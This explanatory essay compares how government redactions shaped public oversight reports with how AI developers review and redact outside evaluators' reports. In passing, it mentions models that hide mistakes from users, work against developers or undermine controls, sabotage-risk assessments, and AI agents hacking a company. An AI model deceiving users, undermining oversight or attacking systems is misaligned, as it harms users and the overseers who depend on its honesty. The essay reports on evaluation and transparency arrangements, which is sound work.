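The panel's backlog makes it nearly useless for a report about a current programme. Requesters may also be unable to get a committee's report. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the Senate's full torture report belonged to Congress, even though agencies held copies, so the public could not demand it from them under the Freedom of Information Act.

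**The Assassination Records Review Board** had the strongest powers of the three. Congress created it in 1992 to open the government's files on the killing of President Kennedy. The law required its five members to be private citizens who had taken no part in earlier investigations of the assassination. It also set a presumption that every record should be public, so an agency that wanted to keep one secret had to produce "clear and convincing evidence" of the harm that release would do.

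The Board reviewed the records between 1994 and 1998. Once it decided to release an executive branch record, only the President could stop the release. He had 30 days to do so and could not delegate the decision. The FBI appealed some early rulings to President Clinton but later withdrew the appeals, and Clinton overturned none of the Board's decisions. When the Board agreed to hide a name, it often supplied a substitute phrase so that readers could still follow the document.

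The delays after the Board closed suggest how much it had mattered. The law required all remaining records to be released by October 2017 unless the President certified that some still needed protection. With no board to insist on evidence, the agencies had to persuade only the President, and both Trump and Biden granted extensions at their request. In January 2025 Trump ordered the remaining records released, and the National Archives began publishing them that March.

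Kennedy had been dead for thirty years when the Board started, and most of the sources and methods in the files were obsolete. A similar board for current programmes would face harder cases and need members who could judge them. But the burden of proof would still be on the agency to show why a passage in a new report was dangerous.

### Ordering a release by law

Congress can also pass a law about a single document. In June 2005, the CIA's inspector general finished a report on whether agency officers should answer for failures before the September 11 attacks. It recommended that the agency consider disciplining several senior people, including former director George Tenet. The CIA's leaders declined and kept the report secret.

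Two years later Congress required the CIA's director to publish the report's summary within 30 days, declassified as far as national security allowed, and to send Congress a secret annex giving the reason for each cut. The requirement was part of the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act, which also made the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board independent. President Bush signed the law on 3 August 2007, and the CIA published the summary on 21 August. Michael Hayden, the director, made clear that he had not wanted to release it.

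According to the summary, 50 to 60 people at the agency had read messages about the travel of two future hijackers in early 2000. The CIA did not put the two on a watch list until August 2001. Readers learned this six years after the attacks and eighteen days after the law took effect.

The law let the CIA choose the redactions but required it to release something. Because of the annex, the agency also had to defend each cut to people who could check its reasons against the full text. Bush could not veto the clause without vetoing the large and popular security bill that contained it. Few overseers will find a bill like that to attach a clause to when they need one, and an inspector general cannot introduce a bill at all.

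### How the routes compare

| Route | Speed | Who decides | How the executive can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate's Section 8 | About a month if the Senate is sitting; no completed case | Committee, then the full Senate | It can force a Senate vote but has no veto |
| House Rule X | Days, if the President does not object | Committee majority, then the full House | It can force a House vote but has no veto |
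| Speech in Congress | One night in 1971 | A single member | It can't, but the chamber can punish the member |
| President's order | Four days in 2018; about five years for the House report released in 2025 | The President | By doing nothing |
| Public Interest Declassification Board | No deadline | Advisers from outside the agencies | By ignoring the advice |
| Appeals panel | Years | Officials from other parts of the executive | Appeal to the President |
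| Assassination Records Review Board | Four years for a very large collection | Private citizens | A personal decision by the President |
| Law ordering release | 18 days after signature in 2007, but two years after the report | Congress and the President | Veto, or redactions within the released text |

The table makes Congress's own procedures look better than they have been in practice. They are quick and the President cannot veto the result, but a committee has to start them, and its members may share the President's party, fear being blamed or need the agency's help again soon. Rule X also lets the majority party choose which document to publish. In 2018 the Republicans used it to publish their side first.

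These arrangements can usefully be judged by what happens if nobody acts. In an ordinary classification review the passage stays secret, and the British committee's report stayed in Johnson's office. Under Section 8 the committee becomes free to publish after five days, and under the 1992 law the Kennedy record came out unless the President intervened. Officials are busy and are rarely punished for keeping something secret, so this default probably matters more than the standard of harm they are supposed to apply.

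The Kennedy board came closest to combining independence with binding decisions, because its members did not need the agencies' goodwill for a later investigation or have to win an election. Congress gave the board this authority over files that were already about thirty years old, and has never given an outside board the same authority over an overseer's report on a programme that is still running.

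## Checking what redactions removed

While a passage is secret, outsiders can only guess why the reviewers cut it. But the executive sometimes releases a fuller version of the report later, and then anyone can compare the two and see what the reviewers had removed.

### Sorting the restored text

The method is simple, if tedious. Mark every passage that appears only in the later version, and ask what it would have told readers on the day the first version came out. Most passages fit one of four groups:

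- A source or technique, such as an informant's name or a way of intercepting calls. Cutting it is what classification is for.
- A fact already public. The reviewers may have followed the rules, because a leaked secret stays classified, but the cut protected very little.
- An embarrassing fact, such as a missed warning, that an adversary would have no obvious use for.
- Context that alters a finding. This is a number, date or caveat that changes how readers should take a sentence they could see all along.

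A passage can belong to more than one group. For example, it might name an informant and also show that the FBI ignored the informant's warning. If the later version prints the warning but still hides the name, the reviewers could perhaps have done the same the first time. The time between versions also matters, because many secrets lose their value in ten years but few do in four months.

### The 28 pages

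The Bush administration insisted on keeping the "28 pages" section of the 2002 congressional report on the September 11 attacks secret, and none of it was released until July 2016.

The released section, transcribed in McGlinchey's *The Declassified 28 Pages*, opens with a finding that some of the hijackers, while in the United States, had contact with and help from people who "may be connected to the Saudi Government". The committees cited a CIA memorandum about alleged financial links between hijackers, Saudi officials and members of the royal family. According to Middle East Eye's *US releases 9/11 investigation's secret 28 pages*, they also described a man, believed to be from the Saudi interior ministry, who seemed to fake a seizure when the FBI questioned him about his links to a hijacker.

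The committees wrote that much of this material had "yet to be independently verified", according to International Business Times' *Declassified US report links Saudi government officials with 9/11 al-Qaeda terrorists*. The Independent reported that the committees considered a full investigation of the Saudi connection beyond the scope of their inquiry and passed what they had to the FBI and the CIA.

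Officials were no more confident in 2016. The intelligence agencies stressed in their release statement, reproduced by The Black Vault, that publishing the section did not mean they agreed that it was accurate. Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that the agencies and the 9/11 Commission had looked into the questions and were "never able to find sufficient evidence", according to Fortune (2016). On the same day, the agencies released a summary of a separate assessment, which found that people associated with or sympathetic to Osama bin Laden's network had infiltrated the Saudi government. Some relatives of the victims thought the Obama administration was playing down real clues.

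Some of the section probably did concern sources and techniques, because the 2016 version still had 97 redactions, according to *With Powerful Videos, 9/11 Families Push Congress on JASTA*. Middle East Eye put them at about three pages of text. The reviewers could also cite foreign relations, since an unproven accusation against an ally plainly affects them.

Neither reason explains all the redactions. emptywheel (2016) highlighted that the FBI did not set up a task force on Saudi Arabia's role until the inquiry began to focus on it, more than a year after the attacks. The FBI had also devoted no counterintelligence resources to Saudis before September 11. It is hard to see how al-Qaeda could have used either fact, but both reflect badly on the FBI.

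The cut also hid the committees' caveats. For thirteen years the public knew that Congress had found something about foreign support for the hijackers, and had heard from Bob Graham that the country was Saudi Arabia. But they could not see how tentative the evidence was, which probably made the accusation look stronger than it was in the text. Schiff said he hoped the release would quiet the rumours. Blacking out a whole section spares reviewers from judging it line by line, but it can harm the ally they want to protect more than a partial release would.

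### The footnotes restored in 2020

Michael Horowitz's report on the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, the former Trump campaign adviser, came out on 9 December 2019. In its applications to the surveillance court, the FBI had used reports by Christopher Steele, a former British spy, about links between Donald Trump and Russia. One question was whether Russian intelligence had fed Steele false stories. In the public part of the report, Horowitz wrote that Steele said he had no evidence his reporting was "polluted" with Russian disinformation.

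On 28 January 2020 two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Ron Johnson, sent Attorney General William Barr a public letter and a classified one asking him to declassify four footnotes in the report. They alleged that the report mischaracterised the evidence, according to The Federalist (2020), a conservative online magazine. They complained that the visible text gave readers a different impression from the one the blacked-out footnotes supported.

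The Department of Justice (2020) wrote to Grassley on 2 April that Barr considered it in the public interest to release more, and sent the first footnotes. Richard Grenell, the acting Director of National Intelligence, declassified the rest on 15 April after consulting the heads of the agencies concerned, according to his letter to the senators (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2020). The New York Times' *New Details Hint at Risk of Russian Misinformation in Dossier* (2020) reported that the two releases restored words in more than three dozen footnotes.

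The restored text showed that the FBI had received warnings about Steele's material. In one, a body whose name is still redacted "did not have high confidence" in a subset of his reporting and judged it to be part of "a Russian disinformation campaign". Fox News' *FBI had information Steele dossier was part of 'Russian disinformation campaign'* quotes the footnote. The senators also pointed to information that Russian intelligence knew about Steele's project before the FBI opened its investigation.

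This context alters a finding. Readers in December saw Steele's denial with little to contradict it, and learned only in April that the FBI's own files contained reports suggesting otherwise. The Federalist argued that the first version had left the impression that Russian disinformation was not an issue at all. That slightly overstates the problem, since Horowitz had mentioned the possibility, but the senators had a good case that the redactions misled people.

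Grassley and Johnson had less support for their claims about what the footnotes proved. They said the FBI's central evidence was "most likely tainted", according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *IG Footnotes*, but the warning that Fox quoted covered only a subset of Steele's reports. In a letter to the FBI's director the next day, the senators wrote only that disinformation "may have been widespread" (Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2020). The New York Times was similarly cautious, and emptywheel's *The DOJ IG Footnotes Show FBI Doing What They Do* (2020) found the footnotes ambiguous and in places damaging to Trump's account. A restored passage can show that the redacted version was misleading without showing that the opposite was true.

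The redacted text is unlikely to have become much less sensitive in four months. The April version printed the warning but withheld the name of the body that gave it, and the reviewers could probably have done the same in December. By April, two committee chairmen from the President's party had asked for the text, and the Attorney General wanted it released.

Horowitz had put the warnings in his report, and the senators later praised his team's work, so they objected mainly to the redactions. But he might have prevented some of the trouble. When redactions remove a footnote that qualifies a visible sentence, an inspector general can rewrite the sentence or add that classified information bears on it.

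### The two reports on the President's Surveillance Program

After the September 11 attacks, President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect communications inside the United States without court orders, in a programme the NSA code-named Stellarwind. In 2008 Congress required the inspectors general of the agencies involved to review it. Five of them finished in July 2009. The agencies treated the full three-volume report as entirely classified, so the inspectors general published a separate 38-page summary, as DOJ OIG later explained.

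Charlie Savage and The New York Times sued for the full report. The government released a redacted version in April 2015 and removed some of the redactions that September. The table compares the summary with the 2015 text.

| Subject | Public summary, 2009 | Full report, as released in 2015 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the NSA collected | Certain international communications, plus unexplained "Other Intelligence Activities" | Also records of phone and internet contacts in bulk | A technique in 2009, already public by 2015 |
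| Value to the FBI | A "limited role", for classified reasons | 1.2% of sampled leads were significant in one study, and none in another | Context |
| The legal dispute of March 2004 | Lawyers found no legal support for some activities | The NSA was also collecting records that Bush's written orders did not seem to cover | Embarrassing fact and context |
| Closing advice | Monitor how agencies keep and use the information | The same, "particularly information on U.S. persons" | Context |

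The summary shielded almost all the details, according to Hess (2009), *Bush surveillance program was massive*. Much of that secrecy was defensible at the time. Few people knew about the bulk collection in 2009, and a terrorist who learned of it might have stopped using the phone. Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013, and the government had declassified the basics before it released the report, according to the Associated Press' *US releases 6-year-old NSA surveillance report* (2015). The inclusion of the bulk collection in the 2015 text therefore doesn't show that the 2009 reviewers were wrong to hide it.

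The treatment of the FBI studies is harder to defend. The Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) says that FBI managers had concluded, partly from the results of one study, that the programme was "of value". A reader would naturally assume that the study had gone well. The report also quotes Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, as saying that he would not dismiss a programme "based on the percentage of hits", but it does not give the percentage.

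The full text released by the Offices of Inspectors General (2015) shows what had been redacted. In January 2006 about thirty FBI analysts checked a random sample of the phone numbers and email addresses that the NSA had passed on since the programme began. They found that 1.2% of these leads were significant, meaning that they helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected one or recruit an informant. A second study covered all the email leads from August 2004 to January 2006 and found no significant ones. The managers based their conclusion that the programme was "of value" on the first study.

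The studies were rough, and in some ways unfair to the programme. A lead that caused a field office to open an investigation did not count unless it produced one of the three results. About half of the first sample either had never gone to a field office or had no recorded outcome, and the analysts counted these as not significant. Many investigations in the second study were unfinished. The summary had also disclosed that most leads had no connection to terrorism. But "most" could mean 60%, and a citizen deciding whether the surveillance was worth it would judge it differently at 60% than at nearly 99%.

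Officials could argue that terrorists could learn something about their chances of being caught from a success rate. The 2015 version included the rate but kept the number of leads secret, which seems a sensible compromise. That compromise was less obviously available in 2009, when the public did not know what the leads were based on.

The strongest evidence that review hid embarrassing facts comes from comparing the two releases of 2015. Savage (2015), in *George W. Bush Made Retroactive N.S.A. ‘Fix’ After Hospital Room Showdown*, described what the September release added. Bush's orders had let the NSA "acquire" records of calls and emails only if one end was foreign or the message was linked to terrorism. The agency was apparently also gathering purely domestic records in bulk. In March 2004 Bush signed a new order declaring that he had authorised this all along. In the milder wording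 of the 2009 summary, the order "clarified the description" of certain activities.

The public already knew about the bulk collection when the April version came out, so the need to protect the technique can't easily explain why those passages were still missing. DOJ OIG wrote that the September text contained newly declassified information, so at least some of that text had been withheld because it was classified.

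The summary also left out a few words unrelated to techniques. In the full report, the Justice Department's inspector general referred to the programme's "substantial effect" on Americans' privacy, but the summary has only "effect". This change and the missing phrase about "U.S. persons" in the closing advice both soften the privacy concern. They may only be accidents of drafting, since the summary is slightly harsher on another point. The full report criticises White House secrecy for keeping the President from getting the best available advice, while the summary criticises it for undermining the Justice Department's "critical legal function".

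The reviewers left in some embarrassing material. The summary criticises the department for relying on one lawyer, John Yoo, whose analysis was "factually flawed". It also calls Attorney General Alberto Gonzales's testimony to Congress "confusing" and "inaccurate". Like Travis LeBlanc's criticisms of the XKEYSCORE report, these judgements revealed little about how the surveillance worked.

Some of the text that was still secret in 2015 would have helped the agencies. The inspectors general described several cases in which the programme may have contributed to a success, but nearly all the details are blacked out in the released pages. The NSA's inspector general repeated a claim that one discovery "probably saved more lives" than anything else from the programme, but readers can't see what the discovery was. Readers can therefore check the case against the programme more easily than the case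 for it.

More of the text was released in January 2016. The cover note to DOJ OIG's *Report on the President’s Surveillance Program* (2016) lists the 11 pages that had changed. Going by the contents list in DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement* (2009), six of them are in a chapter about prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence from the programme to defendants.

### What the comparison cannot settle

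All three reports have fuller versions because bereaved families and members of Congress campaigned for the 28 pages, two senators demanded the footnotes and a newspaper went to court. People fight hardest over cuts that look unjustified, so the restored passages probably make reviewers look worse than a random sample would. The appeals panel's release rate has the same bias. In a separate suit by The New York Times over other NSA reports, the agency agreed to publish some of the passages the newspaper challenged, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. That agreement is little evidence about the passages nobody challenged.

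The remaining cuts may be justified. Savage (2016) reported that in August 2016 a federal judge ruled against him and his newspaper on the Stellarwind redactions they were still contesting. But outsiders may not know which cuts to contest. Grassley and Johnson could ask for particular footnotes because they had access to classified information about them.

Old redactions also come to look less reasonable than they were at the time. A reader in 2015 needed some effort to remember how little the public had known about the NSA in 2009. So the footnotes are better evidence than the 28 pages, although the officials who released the footnotes had a political interest in doing so.

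The comparison also cannot recover what was never written down. The September 11 inquiry did not investigate the full extent of the Saudi connection, so no release of its report could show how far that connection went. A paragraph that the writers dropped to avoid a fight will be missing from both versions. With a separate summary like the one from 2009, it is also hard to tell who was responsible for a change. The reviewers may have objected to the word "substantial", or the inspectors general may have left it out themselves.

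### Reading a report that is still redacted

Most redacted reports have no fuller version to compare. A reader can still check a few things:

- Look for findings without visible evidence. The "limited role" of Stellarwind was one. Such a finding may be right, but the reader has only the overseer's word for it.
- See whether the cuts cluster in the criticism. Technical chapters will naturally have more black in them, so compare passages on the same subject. If the description of a system is readable and the account of its failures is not, protecting the system is a poor explanation.
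- Look for missing dates. The court renewed the surveillance of Page in April and June 2017, so the date of each warning helps to show whether the FBI carried on in spite of it. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *FBI Ignored Early Warnings that Debunked Anti-Trump Dossier was Russian Disinformation* raised this question when the first footnotes came out.
- Find out whether the overseer says the cuts matter. If it has published no redaction statement, other people who have read the full text may have commented, though they may have political reasons for what they say.

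Guesses based on these signs can be wrong. In February 2020, before any of the footnotes were released, The Federalist tried to work out which four the senators wanted. It ruled out several because their position suggested that they protected FBI methods, and settled on 302, 342, 347 and 350. The Federalist's *9 Key Points From Newly Declassified Report Details On FISA Abuse* (2020) reported that the first three the Justice Department released were 302, 334 and 350, so the magazine had guessed two of the three correctly.

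## What AI developers may now cut from outside evaluators' reports

AI developers and outside evaluators settle by contract what the developer may remove from the evaluator's report. No executive order governs this. Since late 2025, both sides have published enough about these contracts for others to compare them.

Evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and check developers' safety claims. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The companies have also given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they measure and sell model use. Apollo Research studies whether models work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, another nonprofit, investigates how models behave, and the company Goodfire analyses what happens inside them.

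An inspector general can cite a statute when a department withholds a file, but most evaluators depend on the developer's consent. This used to matter less for publication. Evaluators often tested the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). They probably learned few secrets that way. Some now read internal records and test models that the public can't use, so a careless sentence in their reports could do the developer more harm. The developer therefore reads the draft first and removes protected information, a step called confidentiality review, which is the company counterpart of classification review.

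### OpenAI's contracts in 2025

In October 2025 METR published a review of OpenAI's safety tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to become dangerous. METR checked the method and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine of them. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing.

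METR disclosed in a footnote that this approval had led to one "material edit". METR had asked for clear criteria for when a model has "High" capability, a danger level in OpenAI's safety policy. To show how OpenAI had responded, METR's draft pointed to differences between OpenAI's published paper on the tests and an earlier version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential.

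METR wrote that its conclusions did not change. The published review still includes the criticism that OpenAI had not published clear criteria, along with OpenAI's reply that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", which it did not share. So the edit left the criticism in place but removed some of the evidence for it. The missing evidence may have been trivial, and many organisations keep their drafts private, but readers can't tell how much the review changed or whether the changes favoured OpenAI. They do know what kind of evidence is missing and why, which readers of a redacted government report usually don't.

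The following month, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included excerpts from the company's agreements with evaluators. An evaluator may publish its work for research or education only if the use is non-commercial, no confidential information is disclosed without advance permission, and OpenAI approves the publication in writing.

The definition of confidential information includes every model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date and everything such a model produces. It also includes anything the evaluator "created or discovered" by using such a model, so the evaluator's own findings can count as OpenAI's confidential information.

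Suppose an evaluator tests a model in March and finds that it hides its mistakes from users. OpenAI retrains the model and releases the new version in April. The contract counts "versions and snapshots" as separate models, so the March version is still unreleased and the finding about it is still confidential. The public would want to know that the problem had occurred and whether the retraining had fixed it, though OpenAI might reasonably object that the finding no longer describes the product.

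Another excerpt treats all of the evaluator's work product and the terms of the contract as confidential. A third ends confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. After two years, developers will usually have replaced the model. The excerpts also let evaluators disclose what a law or court order requires, provided they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

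OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative. They use different names for the parties and may come from different agreements, so it is possible that no evaluator signed all of them.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the approval clause it published does not limit it to those grounds. A US overseer can reject an agency's comments on accuracy, while an evaluator with this contract needs OpenAI's approval for the whole text.

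OpenAI seems to have made little use of its power to approve evaluators' reports, at least with the reports that came out. It lists METR's and Irregular's assessments of GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on o1 as work that evaluators published after review. METR wrote that its conclusions about GPT-5 did not change during the review. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, though some decline, and it states that payment never depends on the results. None of this shows whether evaluators wrote other reports that OpenAI did not approve.

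### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes its own risk reports and removes sensitive passages from the public versions. It has asked METR to review several of the reports. METR reads the full text, assesses the argument, and in at least some of its reviews also comments on the redactions.

The first review, in October 2025, covered Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed little risk of sabotage. METR read both the redacted and the unredacted drafts and got more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, although it thought Anthropic was overconfident about some of its evidence. It found that the redactions were "justified on balance" by the reasons Anthropic had given publicly and that the public version marked them accurately.

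Few government reports come with a public second opinion like this. METR has read the text missing from Anthropic's report, so readers don't have to rely on the company's word that it is sensitive. They still have to trust METR, which published its opinion of that text by agreement with Anthropic.

METR's early access created another difficulty, because a developer that sees criticism before publication can correct its own report, leaving the review with criticisms of sentences that readers can no longer find. When Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, METR published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March and described the differences. METR recommended the first review to readers because it covered the report as METR had originally received it.

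METR did the same in May 2026 with a more critical review. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Part of the argument relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative.

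With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Publishing this can't have been comfortable for Anthropic, though METR did agree that the risk was very low. A review that found a high risk would be a harder test of the arrangement.

As late as October 2026, Anthropic still had the right to veto publication of an outside review and to redact any part of it, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They wrote that Anthropic made no redactions, and that they made minor edits after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions. METR had agreed to this review before Anthropic announced new arrangements for evaluators, and expected the terms of future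 reviews to differ.

Statements like this one can reassure readers about a particular review, but they can't show how often a developer uses its veto, because a vetoed review is never published.

### The joint report on four developers

In May 2026 METR published a report on the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It did not have to get the companies' approval for the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how this worked:

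1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, as a notice and not a request for approval. It made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

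Like the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2014, METR got permission to release facts before it wrote the public text. This kept companies from delaying the report by arguing about its wording, though they could still withhold evidence. Because the companies had the private reports, they could probably predict how METR would use each fact better than the agencies could predict how the Board would.

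Any company could also withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the first non-public fact for publication. On this timetable, a company could have received its private report, disliked it and withdrawn without the public learning that it had taken part. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether another withdrew.

METR published a redaction statement covering all four. In it, METR said that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR admitted that deciding what was important was "a subjective judgment call". The companies also removed some "interesting pieces of color" that supported the report's main claims, but METR did not think these important enough to mention individually.

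METR also said that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and had "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It said that its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced the design of the process, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

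METR deserves credit for disclosing these omissions, but it did so only in general terms, so readers can't tell which companies benefited. Leaving out comparisons is a bigger loss than leaving out weak claims, which an editor might have cut from any report. Readers of a report on four developers may well want to know which is the most careful.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and records. Its first announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

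A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started getting "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic would keep private some information that could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

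Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the study, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR said that it was free to share its "highest-level conclusions about risk", but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

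Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason has merit, because if the study revealed which internal methods had sped up Anthropic's research, competitors could copy them, and publication would spread the acceleration that METR had come to assess. A government agency can make a similar argument for keeping a surveillance technique secret. But a developer also profits from keeping methods away from competitors, even when the methods have nothing to do with safety, so its commercial interest in secrecy can be hard to separate from the public's.

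METR responded to the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table and its notes in the text describe every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, but they can't interpret the missing evidence themselves. This matters more than usual because, according to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

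Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had set a much higher standard. Cotra had worked on METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Cotra argued that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If the evidence is public, other developers can learn from it, and independent scientists can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra wrote that a careful reader's interpretation of the Hugging Face report would be "about as good as mine". Cotra accepted that redactions to protect intellectual property would make perfect openness impossible. But the November study was missing most of the best evidence, so no outsider could claim to interpret it about as well as its evaluators.

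On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it used a private version of the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, which differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version said that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of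 Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false. But without the caveat, a reader could have taken the true figure to be 1.3. Like the footnotes missing from Horowitz's 2019 report, the private wording is context that alters a finding. The caveat also seems of little use to a competitor. Readers learned of the difference within about three months, presumably with Anthropic's agreement, since Anthropic could redact anything non-public that METR wrote.

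### The pilots at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company's protocols cover dispute resolution, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, and "publication and responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, responsible disclosure usually means giving the owner of a faulty system time to fix it before anyone publishes the fault. Some delay is sensible if a report describes a way around a safeguard.

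**Transluce** will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, starting in early December. It has editorial control of its report, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI gets the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined.

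A second restriction excludes whole findings from the public report. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but its agreement forbids it to publish results about such models, so the report will cover only models that OpenAI has released.

This restriction removes much of what the public might hope to learn from embedded evaluators. As Apollo Research pointed out in September, some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, often long before release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on a released model but failed on an internal one, it could publish only the first finding. It could presumably add that restrictions had affected its conclusions, which would lead an attentive reader to suspect a problem without being able to identify it.

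OpenAI has reasons for the restriction. Results on an unreleased model could show competitors how far its research has got, and the model may change a good deal before release. But OpenAI's 2025 contract allowed publication of such results with the company's approval, and the Transluce announcement mentions no such exception.

The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that Transluce describes as independent. This resembles the handling of an inspector general's classified report, except that such reports also go to Congress, which is outside the agency.

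The committee also hears disputes. Transluce must first take a disagreement about redactions or access to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and the committee, and if that fails, it can approach the committee directly. The announcement does not cover what happens if Transluce still refuses to make a cut. OpenAI can "request" redactions, which suggests that Transluce can decline, but Transluce also warns that redactions could limit how much evidence it can share.

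**Apollo Research** has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. It plans two public reports. One will cover training, and the other will cover testing, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect such attempts. Because the second report covers internal use, OpenAI may not have restricted Apollo in the same way as Transluce.

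According to Apollo's account of its terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and its readers' ability to assess them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls this right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

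Despite the ban on cuts to unfavourable findings, OpenAI can still cut one if it has another reason, and nearly any detailed evidence from inside a developer will contain something confidential. Section 1.7 of Obama's order, which forbids secrecy meant to prevent embarrassment, has the same weakness. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a cut is probably more useful to readers than the ban, because it doesn't depend on proving OpenAI's motives.

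Apollo also can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. If Apollo finds logs that show the gap, it can publish the finding, subject to redaction. If there are no logs, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

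The rule protects OpenAI from having a guess or a joke printed as fact, and an attested statement is more useful to readers than an anonymous remark. But it also lets the company decide whether true and embarrassing testimony appears, and asking for an attestation may reveal who talked. An inspector general has more freedom. Stebbins reported what a Central Command official had told investigators, though it undercut Defense Secretary Hegseth, and nobody at the Pentagon had to attest to it first. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in October for what the company called a breach of trust, so employees may be cautious anyway.

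Apollo may not hear many such remarks. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. It expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

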